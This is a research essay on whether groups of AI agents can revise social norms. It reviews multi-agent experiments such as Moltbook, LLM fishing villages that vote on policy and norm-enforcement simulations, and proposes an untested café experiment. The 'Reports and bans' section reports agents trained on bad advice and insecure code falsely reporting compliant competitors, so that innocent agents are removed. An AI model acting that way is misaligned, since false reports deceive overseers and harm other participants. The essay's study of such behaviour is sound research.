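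*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found almost the opposite effect of group size in groups of 20 to 500 agents that could see a list of the others' opinions. In larger groups, the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew, while the model's own bias tended to weaken. The paper suggests that a long list of other agents' opinions dilutes the agent's own leaning.

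The two results are compatible. The naming game starts without a majority, and each agent sees one partner at a time, so a small leaning can build up over many interactions. If all the agents can see each other's opinions, an existing majority can keep the group from changing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that groups of language models can get trapped in states that conflict with their own preferences. A large group of agents might therefore keep an outdated convention if its members can all see that the others still follow it.

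### When somebody objects

Moltbook is a social network where users' AI agents post and comment. Unlike players in the naming game, these agents can object to what others do, as people can on an internet forum.

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five communities on Moltbook with similar ones on Reddit, such as the philosophy forums on both sites. The Moltbook data covered about three weeks in early 2026. Most of the Reddit comments dated from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. The researchers searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find replies that challenged an earlier comment, then checked what the earlier commenter did next.

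On Reddit, 40.9% of challenged authors came back to the discussion, compared with 1.2% on Moltbook. The researchers also had a language model judge whether authors repaired the problem by clarifying, correcting themselves, apologising and adjusting, or giving evidence. The author returned and made a real repair, in an exchange of at least two comments, in 34.4% of a sample of Reddit challenges and in 4 of 1,005 cases on Moltbook.

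The search phrases worked much worse on Moltbook, which weakens the comparison. Only about 22% of the replies they found there were challenges, compared with 66% on Reddit, so many Moltbook authors who seemed to be ignoring criticism had received none. After a correction for this, a challenge on Reddit was still about 11 times as likely as one on Moltbook to get a reply from someone.

Criticism seems to explain only a small part of the difference between Reddit and Moltbook. About two thirds of Reddit comments replied to another comment, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook, where agents mostly responded to the original post. Even on Reddit, a challenge raised the chance that an author would return by only 6.1 percentage points compared with other replies at a similar depth in the same discussion. Moltbook agents rarely returned after any kind of reply.

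To test whether the models could do more, Zhang and colleagues gave the same challenges to four of them and varied what each could read. GPT-5.4 responded with signs of repair 40.9% of the time when it could read the challenge, but only 7.8% of the time when it could not. The rate was 7.3% when it instead read a comment on the same topic that did not challenge anything, so the model was reacting to the disagreement and not just to having more text to read.

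This fits Jacniacki and Bilski's finding that models in group chats usually responded to direct reprimands. In those chats, the reprimand was part of the conversation the model had to continue, whereas an agent on a forum must first return to the discussion and read the reply.

The changes in these exchanges were mainly in wording. Someone who writes "to clarify" may then defend the same claim as before, and an agent that admits a mistake may repeat it in its next post. Zhang and colleagues found only weak evidence that Reddit users who had been challenged wrote differently afterward, and they did not observe a Moltbook community revising a rule. The posts also do not show the agents' private instructions, so it is unclear whether any agents were told to respond to criticism or to ignore it.

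### Voting on a rule

The clearest case of a group changing its stated rule comes from a simulated fishing village in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Ten language model agents share a lake that can hold 300 fish. In each round, every agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake. Agents need a certain number of fish per day and die if their balance falls below zero.

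The fish then breed. If the group leaves R fish in the lake, the stock grows by

rR(1 − R/300),

where r is 0.6 in a rich lake and 0.2 in a harsh one. Growth is greatest when 150 fish remain. A rich lake then produces 45 new fish per round, or 4.5 per villager, while a harsh one produces only 15. If the villagers fish a rich lake down to 30, it produces about 16. The agents do not know this formula and have to learn from what happens to them and their neighbours.

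In each round, a villager can also pay to punish somebody whose behaviour it thinks breaks the community's policy. Every villager then updates its personal strategy and proposes a policy in a sentence or two, and they all vote on the proposals. The winning proposal appears word for word in everyone's prompt in the next round.

In Gupta and colleagues' examples for the rich lake, a GPT-4o village begins with a policy of fishing at full effort. The policy sets an upper limit on effort of 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20, and 0.6 by round 30, where it stays. A DeepSeek-R1 village lowers its target from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.65 after round 40. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with these examples.

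The group's rule changed lastingly here, and behavior seems to have changed too. DeepSeek-R1 villages overfished at first, reached a stable catch after 15 to 20 rounds, and later increased it slightly. This pattern roughly matches the wording of the policy, but the policy may not have caused it, because villagers who saw the lake emptying might have fished less anyway.

Reduced versions of the simulation provide some evidence that voting mattered. The researchers ran three models with only voting, with only social learning from successful neighbours, or with neither. Villages with only voting lasted 27.1 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50, compared with 17.6 for those with only social learning and 16.2 for those with neither. Voting worked especially well in villages whose members started with selfish strategies, which lasted 38.2 rounds. But the benefit depended on the model, as GPT-4o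 villages with only voting lasted just 16.7 rounds.

In some cases, agents changed their written norms in ways their behavior could not match. By round 50, the DeepSeek-R1 village's policy required successful villagers to give part of their income to poorer ones and named two villagers who should receive help first, but the simulation has no way for one villager to give fish to another. Someone who read only the policy would think the village had begun to redistribute wealth.

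The prompt also made it much easier for the agents to change their norms. It included a goal, since agents would die if their balance became negative, and a statement that the community had a shared policy. The agents then had to make a new proposal in every round, so none of them had to notice that the old policy was failing or risk being the first to say so. People who want to change a norm usually have no such regular opportunity. The agents did work out the content of the policies themselves, although they started with a personal strategy such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

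It is also unclear how far the villagers held one another to the policy. Cooperation collapsed when Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment partway through some runs, but the agents in those runs followed simple programmed rules. Gupta and colleagues do not report the same test with language models, so the policy could be closer to an instruction that each agent reads and follows than to a norm that the agents enforce.

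Finally, the lake's growth rate stayed the same throughout each run. Fishing at full effort was never sustainable, so the villages were replacing a bad first guess with something better. A harder test would let a village settle on a policy that works, then change the growth rate so that the villagers had to give it up.

Two other projects study how norms evolve among language model agents. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) on the donor game, in which generosity can evolve through reciprocity and reputation. This change happens over generations of agents, so a group can become more generous without any agent revising its view. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) studied metanorms among agents that communicate in natural language. Metanorms could make norms much harder to revise, because an agent that risks punishment for letting a violation pass has a reason to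 keep enforcing a rule it no longer supports.

### Reports and bans

Communities can also exclude those who break their rules. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that advertise products, compete as chatbots or fish from a shared lake. The prompts gave each agent a competitive goal, such as attracting as much attention as possible, and a list of norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report one another for violations. In the simplest version, any reported agent was immediately removed and earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

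A ban changes the conduct of the banned agent, but it may not change how the others behave. Ye and Steinhardt judged their systems mainly by how many compliant and non-compliant agents the systems removed, which doesn't show whether the remaining agents changed. Suppose half of a group makes deceptive claims in 40% of its posts and the other half in 10%. Banning the first half would lower the group's rate from 25% to 10%, even if the remaining agents learned nothing and behaved as before.

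The reporting system did lead to one new behaviour, in which some agents reported competitors that had done nothing wrong. The researchers had trained some of these agents on unrelated bad advice and insecure computer code but had never taught them to make false reports. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, bans then removed compliant agents almost as fast as the others. An agent trying to infer the norms from these bans would have learned very little about which behaviour they were meant to prevent.

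## Does a fixed environment rule out norm change in principle?

Gupta and colleagues' fishing villagers wrote a duty to share into their policy, but they had no way to give anyone a fish in their environment. A fixed environment can therefore make some norms impossible to follow. Some critics doubt that agents trained in such environments could adapt norms at all. These critics confuse three possible limits: the rules of the environment never change, the training covers too few situations or rewards too few skills, or the agent has stopped learning.

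### Rules that never change

Fixed rules can't be the only obstacle to norm change, because people revise norms under them. In Andreoni and colleagues' blue and green game, participants could choose only between two colours, and a set procedure determined when their preferences changed. Groups with a low enough tipping threshold still abandoned the norm of choosing blue.

A world with fixed rules can contain new events. Suppose that berries of one colour are poisonous, and that at every step there is a 1% chance that the poison moves to another colour. This rule never changes, but the agents face a new danger every 100 steps on average, and the taboo on the old colour loses its purpose. The world is still an ordinary Markov game, in which the poisonous colour is part of the state. Köster and colleagues kept the poison in the pink berries because that suited their experiment, not because a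 fixed environment required it.

A sceptic can correctly reply that the minds of the people in the blue and green game had developed outside the laboratory. But this reply shifts the question from the rules to what agents have learned to do under them.

Designers also decide which acts exist, so agents cannot develop norms about an act that their world lacks, such as giving away fish. But even a few acts allow a huge number of norms. With 5 acts and 10 situations, a group could allow or forbid each of 50 combinations, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible sets of prohibitions.

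The designers of the berry worlds also stipulated that the beam was a punishment. Among people, convention determines what counts as a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* recounts how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so they had to use stronger and stronger ones. Agents with a single predefined punishment can't develop their own conventions about what counts as a sanction. But a fixed world doesn't need a predefined punishment. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs could only set prices, and price cuts became punishments because of how the programs used them.

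An agent in a fixed game also keeps facing new problems when the other players are learning. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places white stones, the game becomes something like Go. The rules stay the same, but each player's improvement changes the problem the other faces. Leibo and his colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, because it arises from the agents' own competition and cooperation.

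Leibo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they expect the challenges to become more complex only under certain conditions. Some groups stop producing new challenges. Once Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had settled on a colour to plant and punished those that planted other colours, they gave one another little reason to try anything else. Agents that learn together can therefore entrench a norm as well as disrupt it.

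Autocurricula also usually lack conversation. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (2021) notes that they do not allow explicit interaction through speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising or requesting. Agents without speech acts can break a rule, but they can't object to it or propose another.

### Purposes and agreements

People sometimes drop a rule because they understand what it does. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) gives the example of handshakes, which many Europeans gave up within weeks at the start of the pandemic, after health authorities advised against habits that spread the disease. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to avoid pink berries without learning what the taboo was for, so if the blue berries became the poisonous ones instead, the agents could not work out that the taboo should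 change too.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot recognise existing norms, adapt them or understand their deeper functions. In their view, the underlying problem is that a ranking of preferences records what someone prefers but not why. If a society comes to reject slavery, such a ranking shows only that tastes have changed. They also describe an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed as a mark of identity. A moderator that understood the purpose of the rule against the slur could see that the rule should not apply to them.

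Edelman and his colleagues suggest that agents could adapt rules by considering what everyone could agree to. In virtual bargaining, an agent works out the deal the parties would reach if they could negotiate. In universalisation, it considers what would happen if everyone reasoned as it does.

The growth formula for Gupta and colleagues' rich lake shows how universalisation differs from learning by reward. Suppose the lake holds 195 fish and each of the ten villagers takes 4.5. The remaining 150 fish produce 45 more, so the lake returns to 195. If one villager takes 9 instead, it doubles its catch and the lake still recovers to 190. But if all ten take 9, the lake recovers to only 146, and after another such round to 83, which is too few for everyone to take 9 again. A villager that learns only from its own next catch is rewarded for taking more, while one that universalises can work out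 what would happen if everyone took 9 and reject the idea before anyone tries it.

Edelman and colleagues support their view of reinforcement learning with conceptual arguments rather than experiments, and the view is too sweeping. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned to recognise what their group punished, but not the reasons for the punishment. One remedy Edelman and colleagues propose is the norm-augmented Markov game, which Oldenburg and Tan used. Its rules can be as fixed as those of the berry world, so Edelman and colleagues are really objecting to what the agents represent and what their training rewards, not to the fixed environment.

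A designer could build a fixed world in which agents do better if they explain rules, foresee the effects of changing them and persuade one another. Meta-learning could teach agents a general way of updating, and it would also fit into a single fixed environment if a constant procedure set the norms and the timing of their changes. Nobody has yet shown that such training produces agents that can reason about a norm's purpose. The language models that played villagers debating fishing policy could already do this to some extent because they had learned from human text.

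### Do norms require a special kind of mind?

Agents might also need mental mechanisms that no amount of learning from rewards would give them. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes and opposes an influential theory of this kind by Sripada and Stich. They propose that people are born with two mechanisms that evolved for norms. One detects local norms and infers their content, while the other stores them and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. Supporters point to how early children enforce rules. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish someone for sharing unequally with others.

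If Sripada and Stich are right, a general-purpose learner lacks two important mechanisms, but designers may be able to add them. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had a classifier that learned what the group punished and a built-in reward for punishing it. Together, these resemble much of the two mechanisms.

Heyes argues that people inherit only general-purpose processes, which are found in many species and are enough for the implicit side of norms. The explicit side, which people need for commentary (talk about what is appropriate), develops in childhood, when social interaction builds it out of reasoning and the ability to think about other minds. This gives qualified support to the idea that artificial agents could acquire norms, since reinforcement learning agents may already have a rough equivalent of what people inherit. But nobody in a berry world brings them up or talks to them, so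 they have no way to develop the explicit side, which people use to discuss whether a rule should change. Heyes presents her theory as a framework for testing, not as proven.

Chimpanzees pose a problem for the idea that general learning is enough. They learn well, but Monsó and Moore find little evidence that they enforce norms. In one study Monsó and Moore cite, chimpanzees looked longer at videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of aggression towards adults, but only one showed any sign of being upset.

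Monsó and Moore also think Heyes still has to explain how people came to use the language of norms. Someone who says "I do not like your behavior" reports their own reaction, while someone who says "Your behavior is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that holds for more than the speaker.

Tomasello can explain this, because he thinks that humans evolved the skills and motives for shared intentionality. If norms require shared intentionality, the pricing programs never had a norm to revise, but that does not show that fixed rules prevent norm change. In Tomasello's theory, our ancestors developed shared intentionality under the pressures of living in complex social groups, while the laws of nature stayed the same. Training could perhaps do something similar, but evolution took place in a much richer world and over far more time than any experiment.

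### A theory of rapid norm change

Leibo is also the lead author of a theory that models a person as an actor with something like a language model in their brain. The actor decides what to do by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The theory starts with neither rewards nor shared intentions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* introduced it in 2024, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* revised it in 2026.

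The answers depend heavily on precedent. Suppose we could replace a fraction f of the handshakes in someone's memories of greetings with nods. The more we replaced, the more likely the person would be to nod. The smallest f that raises the probability of nodding above a chosen level, such as 90%, measures how much new precedent it takes to change that person's habit. One unusual greeting adds very little precedent, which is why, according to the theory, only collective action can change established norms.

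Sanctions also work through memory. Someone who hears that a colleague got a cold look for offering a hand becomes less likely to offer one. Gossip can therefore change the behaviour of many people who neither broke the rule nor saw anyone break it. In most of the game worlds, by contrast, punishment matters mainly because it reduces the offender's reward.

Norms can change quickly when these effects reinforce one another. Observers who see a disapproving look learn that handshakes are unwelcome, and the look sets a precedent for giving more of them. People who already disliked the old norm then lose less by abandoning it. Suppose everyone in an office who still wears a tie frowns at those who do not, and each frown takes 1 point from the person who receives it. A worker who would gain 12.5 points from going without a tie keeps wearing one while 13 or more colleagues do. Once the number drops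 to 12, this worker stops too, and the next person faces one frown fewer. If enough of the others would gain nearly as much, the whole office can change within days without any change in taste.

How fast a norm can change also depends on where people store it. The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. People retrieve explicit norms from memory, so an announcement can add or replace one at once, and legislatures have rules for changing laws. Implicit norms are part of the network's weights, and only repetition changes them. People may at first obey a new law only where someone could enforce it, and later follow it even when alone.

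In this theory, good arguments do little to change implicit norms directly, though an argument can have an effect if people repeat it until it becomes part of how they think. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found that some people condemned harmless private acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and did not change their minds when they ran out of reasons. This weakens the case that agents must reason about purposes to revise norms. But Haidt's evidence shows only that a norm can survive without reasons, and reasons may still help to change one.

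The theory implies that a language model should be able to follow a new rule as soon as the rule enters its prompt, but that habits in its weights should be harder to change and may return when the rule is removed. It also implies that a lone dissenter should usually fail to change a norm that a large enough group can change. The committed minorities in the naming game fit this second prediction, although simpler models of tipping points predict the same thing.

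The theory explains rapid change better than it predicts it. It allows some norms to persist for decades and others to collapse in weeks, but gives no general way to calculate which will happen. It also starts with agents that have already absorbed a human culture, so it can't settle whether agents trained from nothing in a game could revise norms. It does give a reason for caution about such games, because the modeller has to compress a complicated social life into a few rewards, and small changes in those rewards can produce very different results.

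### Old text and frozen weights

Language models learn from richer data than the berry worlds provide, but that data comes from the past. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* points out that a model trained only on text from 1950 would have very different implicit norms about gender and authority from one trained on text from 2025. Coggins and Steinert have a similar worry about robots that learn what is normal from children's stories, since even stories written ten years ago may reflect outdated parenting norms.

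Continually updating the robot is the obvious remedy, but the robot then has to distinguish violations that signal a changing norm from those that don't. Twenty years before Coggins and Steinert wrote, an office worker dressed like Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg would have seemed to break the dress code. In hindsight, such people were among the first to abandon it. A robot that treats them as ordinary violators will adapt too late, but copying every violator would offend people whose norms have not changed.

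A robot that adapts too late could also slow the change by making the old norm look more popular than it is. Suppose that 30 people and 10 robots work in a building, and all the people stop shaking hands. The robots, a quarter of the group, still offer a hand. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, a minority of about that size was enough to overturn a name that a group had settled on. Nobody appears to have tested whether machines could bring back an abandoned norm this way, and people might ignore a robot's example.

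Coggins and Steinert suggest that developers continually train robots on current material. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* similarly concludes that AI systems will have to learn during use if they are to follow changing norms. Users could then manipulate what the systems learn. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to say offensive things. One safeguard is to let a system learn a new norm immediately but not act on it until it has passed safety tests, though this delays adaptation.

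Training text also contains accounts of how norms changed, including how people campaigned against slavery, won the vote for women and ended smoking in public places. A model with frozen weights may therefore recognise the signs that a norm is breaking down, and adjust to them through its prompt or memory. But knowing this history is not enough to predict which of today's norm violators others will follow. Even the best models in NormGym often failed to follow an unfamiliar norm that stayed the same.

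The three limits therefore need different remedies. If a world's rules leave out an act, its agents can't have norms about that act until a designer adds it. The arguments about purposes, agreement and shared intentions concern the range of training, so training in richer worlds might overcome them even if the rules of those worlds never changed. Outdated norms result from frozen weights, and could affect an agent however varied its training was.

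## What experiment would show that artificial agents revise norms?

No published experiment appears to have let artificial agents develop a norm by punishing one another, given them a reason to change it, and checked whether their punishments changed too. Li and colleagues note that real communities can have changing norms and noisy feedback, which NormGym leaves out. An extended version of NormGym could fill much of this gap.

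The easiest extension would be to change the hidden norm halfway through the 200 steps of learning. For the first 100 steps, customers would get a red cross for leaving by any door but the left one, and from step 101 they would get one for using the left door. This would test revision by an individual, meaning whether a newcomer notices a change that others have made.

The newcomer would need a different memory for this test. In NormGym, the newcomer's memory holds its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was penalized. It would therefore remember penalties under the old rule long after it had forgotten later moves that nobody punished.

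To test whether a group can revise its norm, the background agents must also learn, and the agents must decide for themselves who gets a cross.

### A café with three draughty doors

The following design is a constructed example. Nobody has run it, and the payoffs are invented.

Nine learning agents are customers in a café with a left, a bottom and a right door. Three wear orange shirts, three green and three blue. In each round, every customer comes in, runs an errand and leaves. Orange customers get 3 extra points for leaving by the left door, green customers for the bottom door and blue customers for the right door. But every customer loses 2 points for each door that anyone opens during the round, because it lets in a draught.

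If everyone uses their favourite door, all three doors open and each customer ends up with 3 − 6 = −3 points, not counting the errand. If everyone leaves by the left door, orange customers get 1 and the others get −2. Everyone therefore gains if the group shares a door, but they disagree about which one. Customers are also tempted to cheat, because a green customer who leaves by the bottom door while the others use the left one gets −1 instead of −2, and everyone else loses another 2 points.

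Any customer can spend 1 point to give another a red cross, which takes 20 points from the recipient, as in NormGym. Slipping out is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting a cross exceeds 5%. The punisher recovers that point if the cross prevents one later draught, so the experiment doesn't need the added bonus for punishing used in the Classifier Norm Model.

Customers can also post short messages. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, public commentary drives changes in explicit norms by spreading new interpretations. Running some groups without messages would show how much norm revision depends on this commentary.

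The norm has to form before the researchers intervene. Groups play until at least eight of the nine customers leave by the same door in 95 out of 100 consecutive rounds. The researchers then save the group and switch off the crosses in a copy, to check that punishment maintains the norm. They also report how many groups never settled on a door, because the groups that did may be unusual.

Suppose a group has settled on the left door, and then that door's seal breaks. A draught from that door now makes everyone lose 6 points instead of 2. All customers see the same notice, which says only that the left door's seal has broken.

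| What customers do | Group total per round before | Group total per round after |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses their favourite door | −27 | −63 |
| All use the left door | −9 | −45 |
| All use the bottom door, or all use the right | −9 | −9 |

The notice does not specify which door to use or whom to punish. The café needs three doors because, with only two, bad news about one would amount to an instruction to use the other.

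The broken seal also gives nobody a new reason to switch first. A green customer who switches to the bottom door alone now gets −5 instead of −6. This gain of 1 is the same as before, because the others will open the left door anyway. An orange customer who switches alone still loses 5. The group could gain 36 points per round, but only if everyone stops using the left door.

### Three kinds of customer

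A simple reward-follower decides which door to choose and whether to give crosses based on how many points each choice has earned it so far. An imitator does what most others have recently done. A norm-reviser can work out that the group's rule has become harmful and help replace it. The table shows what a group of each kind would probably do after settling on the left door.

| Event | Reward-followers | Imitators | Norm-revisers |
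|---|---|---|---|
| The left door's seal breaks | Keep using the left door and punishing those who don't | Keep using the left door because the others do | Agree on another door, and punish those who still use the left one |
| The researchers switch off crosses | Drift to their favourite doors | Keep using the left door | May keep the norm for a while, but find it harder to enforce |
| A scripted crowd uses the right door and gets a cross each time | Keep using the left door | Follow the crowd | Keep using the left door while the crosses continue |

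Reward-followers may try other doors for a few rounds after the seal breaks, because the left door now brings fewer points than before. They return to the left door when they find the others bring crosses. If the experiment ended too early, researchers could mistake these trials for the start of a new norm.

A group that stays with the left door is harder to interpret. Its members could be reward-followers or imitators, or they could understand the problem but not trust the others to move. Their messages and stated expectations would help distinguish these cases.

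### Events other than a new danger

A public ruling could come from a board that hears customers' complaints. The board should decide a single case, such as whether someone carrying hot soup deserved a cross for taking the nearest door, and leave the group to work out what the ruling means for everyone else.

Rulings may have less effect on old norms than on new questions. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell cite evidence from the Turkana, a pastoralist people in Kenya. Turkana elders can decide how to classify new situations, but have little or no capacity to change long-standing norms. The café's board should therefore rule on both new questions and ones the group settled long ago.

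The researchers could create an unpunished violation by having a scripted customer leave by the wrong door several times and blocking any crosses aimed at that customer. They could introduce dissent by adding three scripted newcomers who refuse to use the group's door and split their visits evenly between the other two doors. The even split would let the newcomers challenge the old norm without demonstrating a particular replacement.

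A group that keeps its norm after a few violations or the arrival of dissenters has not failed, because the door it uses is still as good as any other. Researchers should vary the number of violations and dissenters and see whether the group responds more strongly as those numbers rise.

### Ruling out other explanations

Researchers can save copies of a group of agents, expose one copy to an event, and use the others as controls. Each control tests a different explanation for an apparent norm revision.

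- **An irrelevant event.** The seal breaks on a door that nobody uses. The notice is the same except for the name of the door, and the group has no reason to move. If it moves anyway, the agents may be reacting to any surprise. Another copy with no event at all shows how often groups drift to a new door by themselves.
- **The same rewards without other agents.** A solitary green customer uses the bottom door both before and after the left door's seal breaks, and a blue one uses the right door. An orange one abandons the left door, which now brings −3 instead of the −2 available elsewhere. Solitary customers therefore do not all end up at the same door. If groups do, separate adaptation to the rewards cannot explain it.
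- **No sanctions.** The researchers switch off crosses just before the event. If the group moves just as quickly and keeps to its new door just as well, punishment did not cause the change, and the new pattern may be only a convention or a habit.
- **Unfamiliar events.** Agents trained on many broken seals may simply have learned to change doors whenever they see one. The researchers should therefore leave some kinds of event out of training. Language models have read about most ordinary events, so they need an invented one, such as a lamp that turns blue before a door starts to let in cold air. Its meaning becomes clear only from what follows.
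- **Frozen weights.** One copy keeps training after the event and another does not. If only the first changes its norm, the agents needed more training to revise it. If both change, the agents already had a way to adapt, for example through memory.

Harmless habits would provide a further check for imitation. The experiment could include some customers who always pause at the counter, a habit nobody punishes. Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to ask whether the group would still have punished a response if it had lacked a particular feature. In the café, researchers can replay the same exit with and without the pause, see whether the group punishes each version, and compare the results with what the agents believe.

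### What to measure

The time to switch is the number of rounds between the event and the start of a long run in which at least eight customers use the same new door. Researchers should report the share of groups that switch separately from the share of customers who use a new door. If 60% of all customers use a new door, six in ten groups may have switched completely, or every group may be divided.

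The clearest evidence of revision would be a change in whom the agents punish. Before the event, they would give crosses to customers who avoid the left door, and afterwards to customers who use it. The researchers should measure crosses per exit, because raw counts can mislead. Two crosses for four exits by the left door show stronger disapproval than five crosses for 300 exits by the bottom door. If nobody uses the left door any more, the researchers can add an agent scripted to use it to a copy of the group and see how the others respond.

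Crosses in the café could still be retaliation, since every extra draught harms everyone. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish retaliation, which rests on the victim's own sense of wrong, from third-party punishment, which follows a classification the group shares. To test which one the crosses are, researchers could seat one customer behind glass, where draughts can't harm it. If this customer also starts giving crosses to people who use the left door, it is probably enforcing the group's rule.

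Repairing the seal would test whether the change persists. All three doors would be equally good again, so a group with a new norm would have no reason to go back. If it went back immediately without any change in its crosses, it was probably reacting to the danger. But if the crosses changed back as well, the group may have revised its norm a second time.

To test transfer, the researchers could move the group to NormGym's library and break the seal on whichever door the group now uses. Customers who had learned only to use that door would keep using it, while those who had learned to avoid leaking doors would look for another. Both kinds of customer might have revised their norm in the café, but they would have learned different rules.

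Researchers should record what agents say separately from what they do. Anagnou and Salge suggest checking whether harsher sanctions change an agent's behaviour or only its apology. Researchers should ask a copy of the group what its agents expect or approve of, so that the questions do not enter the original agents' memories and influence their later choices.

### Many groups, and some of them human

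The nine customers in a café influence one another, so together they count as one observation. Ten copies of one group share a history, so they don't replace ten groups that formed separately.

Suppose researchers run three groups with the event and three without, and only the three with the event change. If the event had no effect, three changes among six groups would still fall this way by chance one time in 20. With ten groups in each condition and ten changes in total, eight or more of the changes would occur in the groups with the event by chance only about 1% of the time.

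Researchers also need many runs to find out whether groups can settle on different new doors. If each group has a 10% chance of choosing the less popular door, the chance that no group chooses it is 35% in ten runs and 4% in 30. They should also swap the doors' names between runs, in case a language model prefers the word "right".

Variation between runs is common. Anagnou and Salge review donor game experiments in which runs of the same model had different outcomes, which Vallinder and Hughes attributed to sensitivity to initial conditions. In Horiguchi and colleagues' study of metanorms, agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful ended up cheating almost universally in two of ten runs.

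People can already play NormGym through the same interface as the agents, so human groups could be given the same doors, notices and crosses. Thirty groups of nine would require 270 people per condition, costing about $4,000 for an hour-long session at the $15 an hour that Li and colleagues paid. People could play perhaps only 40 rounds before the event and 40 after, so researchers should compare them with agents that have played the same number. Human results would also show whether the task is too hard. If people failed to agree on a new door too, the agents' failure would be only weak evidence that they cannot revise norms.

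Szekely and colleagues' collective-risk experiment is a good model for measuring expectations but not for forming groups. It reshuffled participants daily, so the people who faced high and low risk in the same order were in effect one large population of about 140. This suited a study of norms among strangers, but the café needs groups that never mix.

Players dropping out is another problem. Szekely and colleagues lost 3 people in one session and 20 in the other, and filled in the missing decisions by copying a random active member of the group. In the café, a stand-in like this would behave like an imitator, so it would be better to have spare players ready.

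Szekely and colleagues asked people for distributions of expectations instead of averages, because distributions can reveal conflicting norms. In the café, players would say how many of the other eight they expect at each door. Someone who expects four people at the left door and four at the right sees a divided group, which an average would hide. Szekely and colleagues avoided punishment because it could have affected how people played, but the café needs it from the start. Some groups should also play without being asked about their expectations, to check whether the questions change what people do.

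Andrighetto and Vriens propose building simulations from experimental data, then comparing models with and without social norms by how well they reproduce what people did. For the café, researchers could fit models of a reward-follower, an imitator and a norm-reviser to data from some of the human groups and test which best predicts behavior in the remaining groups. They could do the same for the artificial groups. They could then use the best models to simulate larger populations and longer periods than experiments with people allow.

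### Existing test platforms

The Melting Pot test suite already has some of the parts needed for this experiment. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 worlds and over 250 tests in which agents meet others that were absent from their training. The tested agents already know the world, so only the other agents are new to them. In visitor mode, the tested agents are a minority, which can show whether they pick up the majority's norms without retraining. In resident mode, they are the majority, and the tests usually examine whether they keep their way of cooperating when they meet a few outsiders.

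Visitor mode tests whether an individual adapts, and resident mode resembles the arrival of dissenters. But the main score is the average reward of the tested agents, which does not show whether they followed a norm or whom they punished. Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent only three times per world, for a billion steps each time. That much training is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but too little to find out whether groups can reach different norms.

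Researchers can add tests to Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) used reinforcement learning to reduce the human work of designing tests, and quickly produced about 85. To test for norm revision, researchers could train two background populations with different norms and replace one with the other partway through a test. Studying revision by a whole group would also require letting the background agents keep learning.

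Concordia is a platform for simulating language model agents in ordinary language. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares its central component, the game master, to the storyteller in Dungeons and Dragons. Agents describe what they try to do, and the game master, also a language model, decides what happens and tells them what they observe. According to *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), one early aim was to find out when sharing a resource gives rise to rules, laws and norms that can govern it.

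This makes Concordia better than a grid world for studying comments and invented sanctions. An agent can snub someone or organise a petition even if no designer has programmed that action. However, the game master has also learned from human text. It may make a snub hurt because snubs usually hurt in stories, and the resulting norm would then come partly from the game master. Researchers could reduce this influence by having a fixed program calculate the consequences while the game master only describes them, or by repeating the experiment with a different model as game master.

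*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest with settings that included haggling and collective action by workers. Entrants wrote the code around a language model but did not choose the model, and the organisers tested their agents in unseen situations. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

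The contest's scoring would also need to change. Smith and colleagues classify strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance and want agents to change only when doing so improves cooperation. A test of revision should also detect a move to a norm that is no better than the old one, or worse.

### Proposals for future tests

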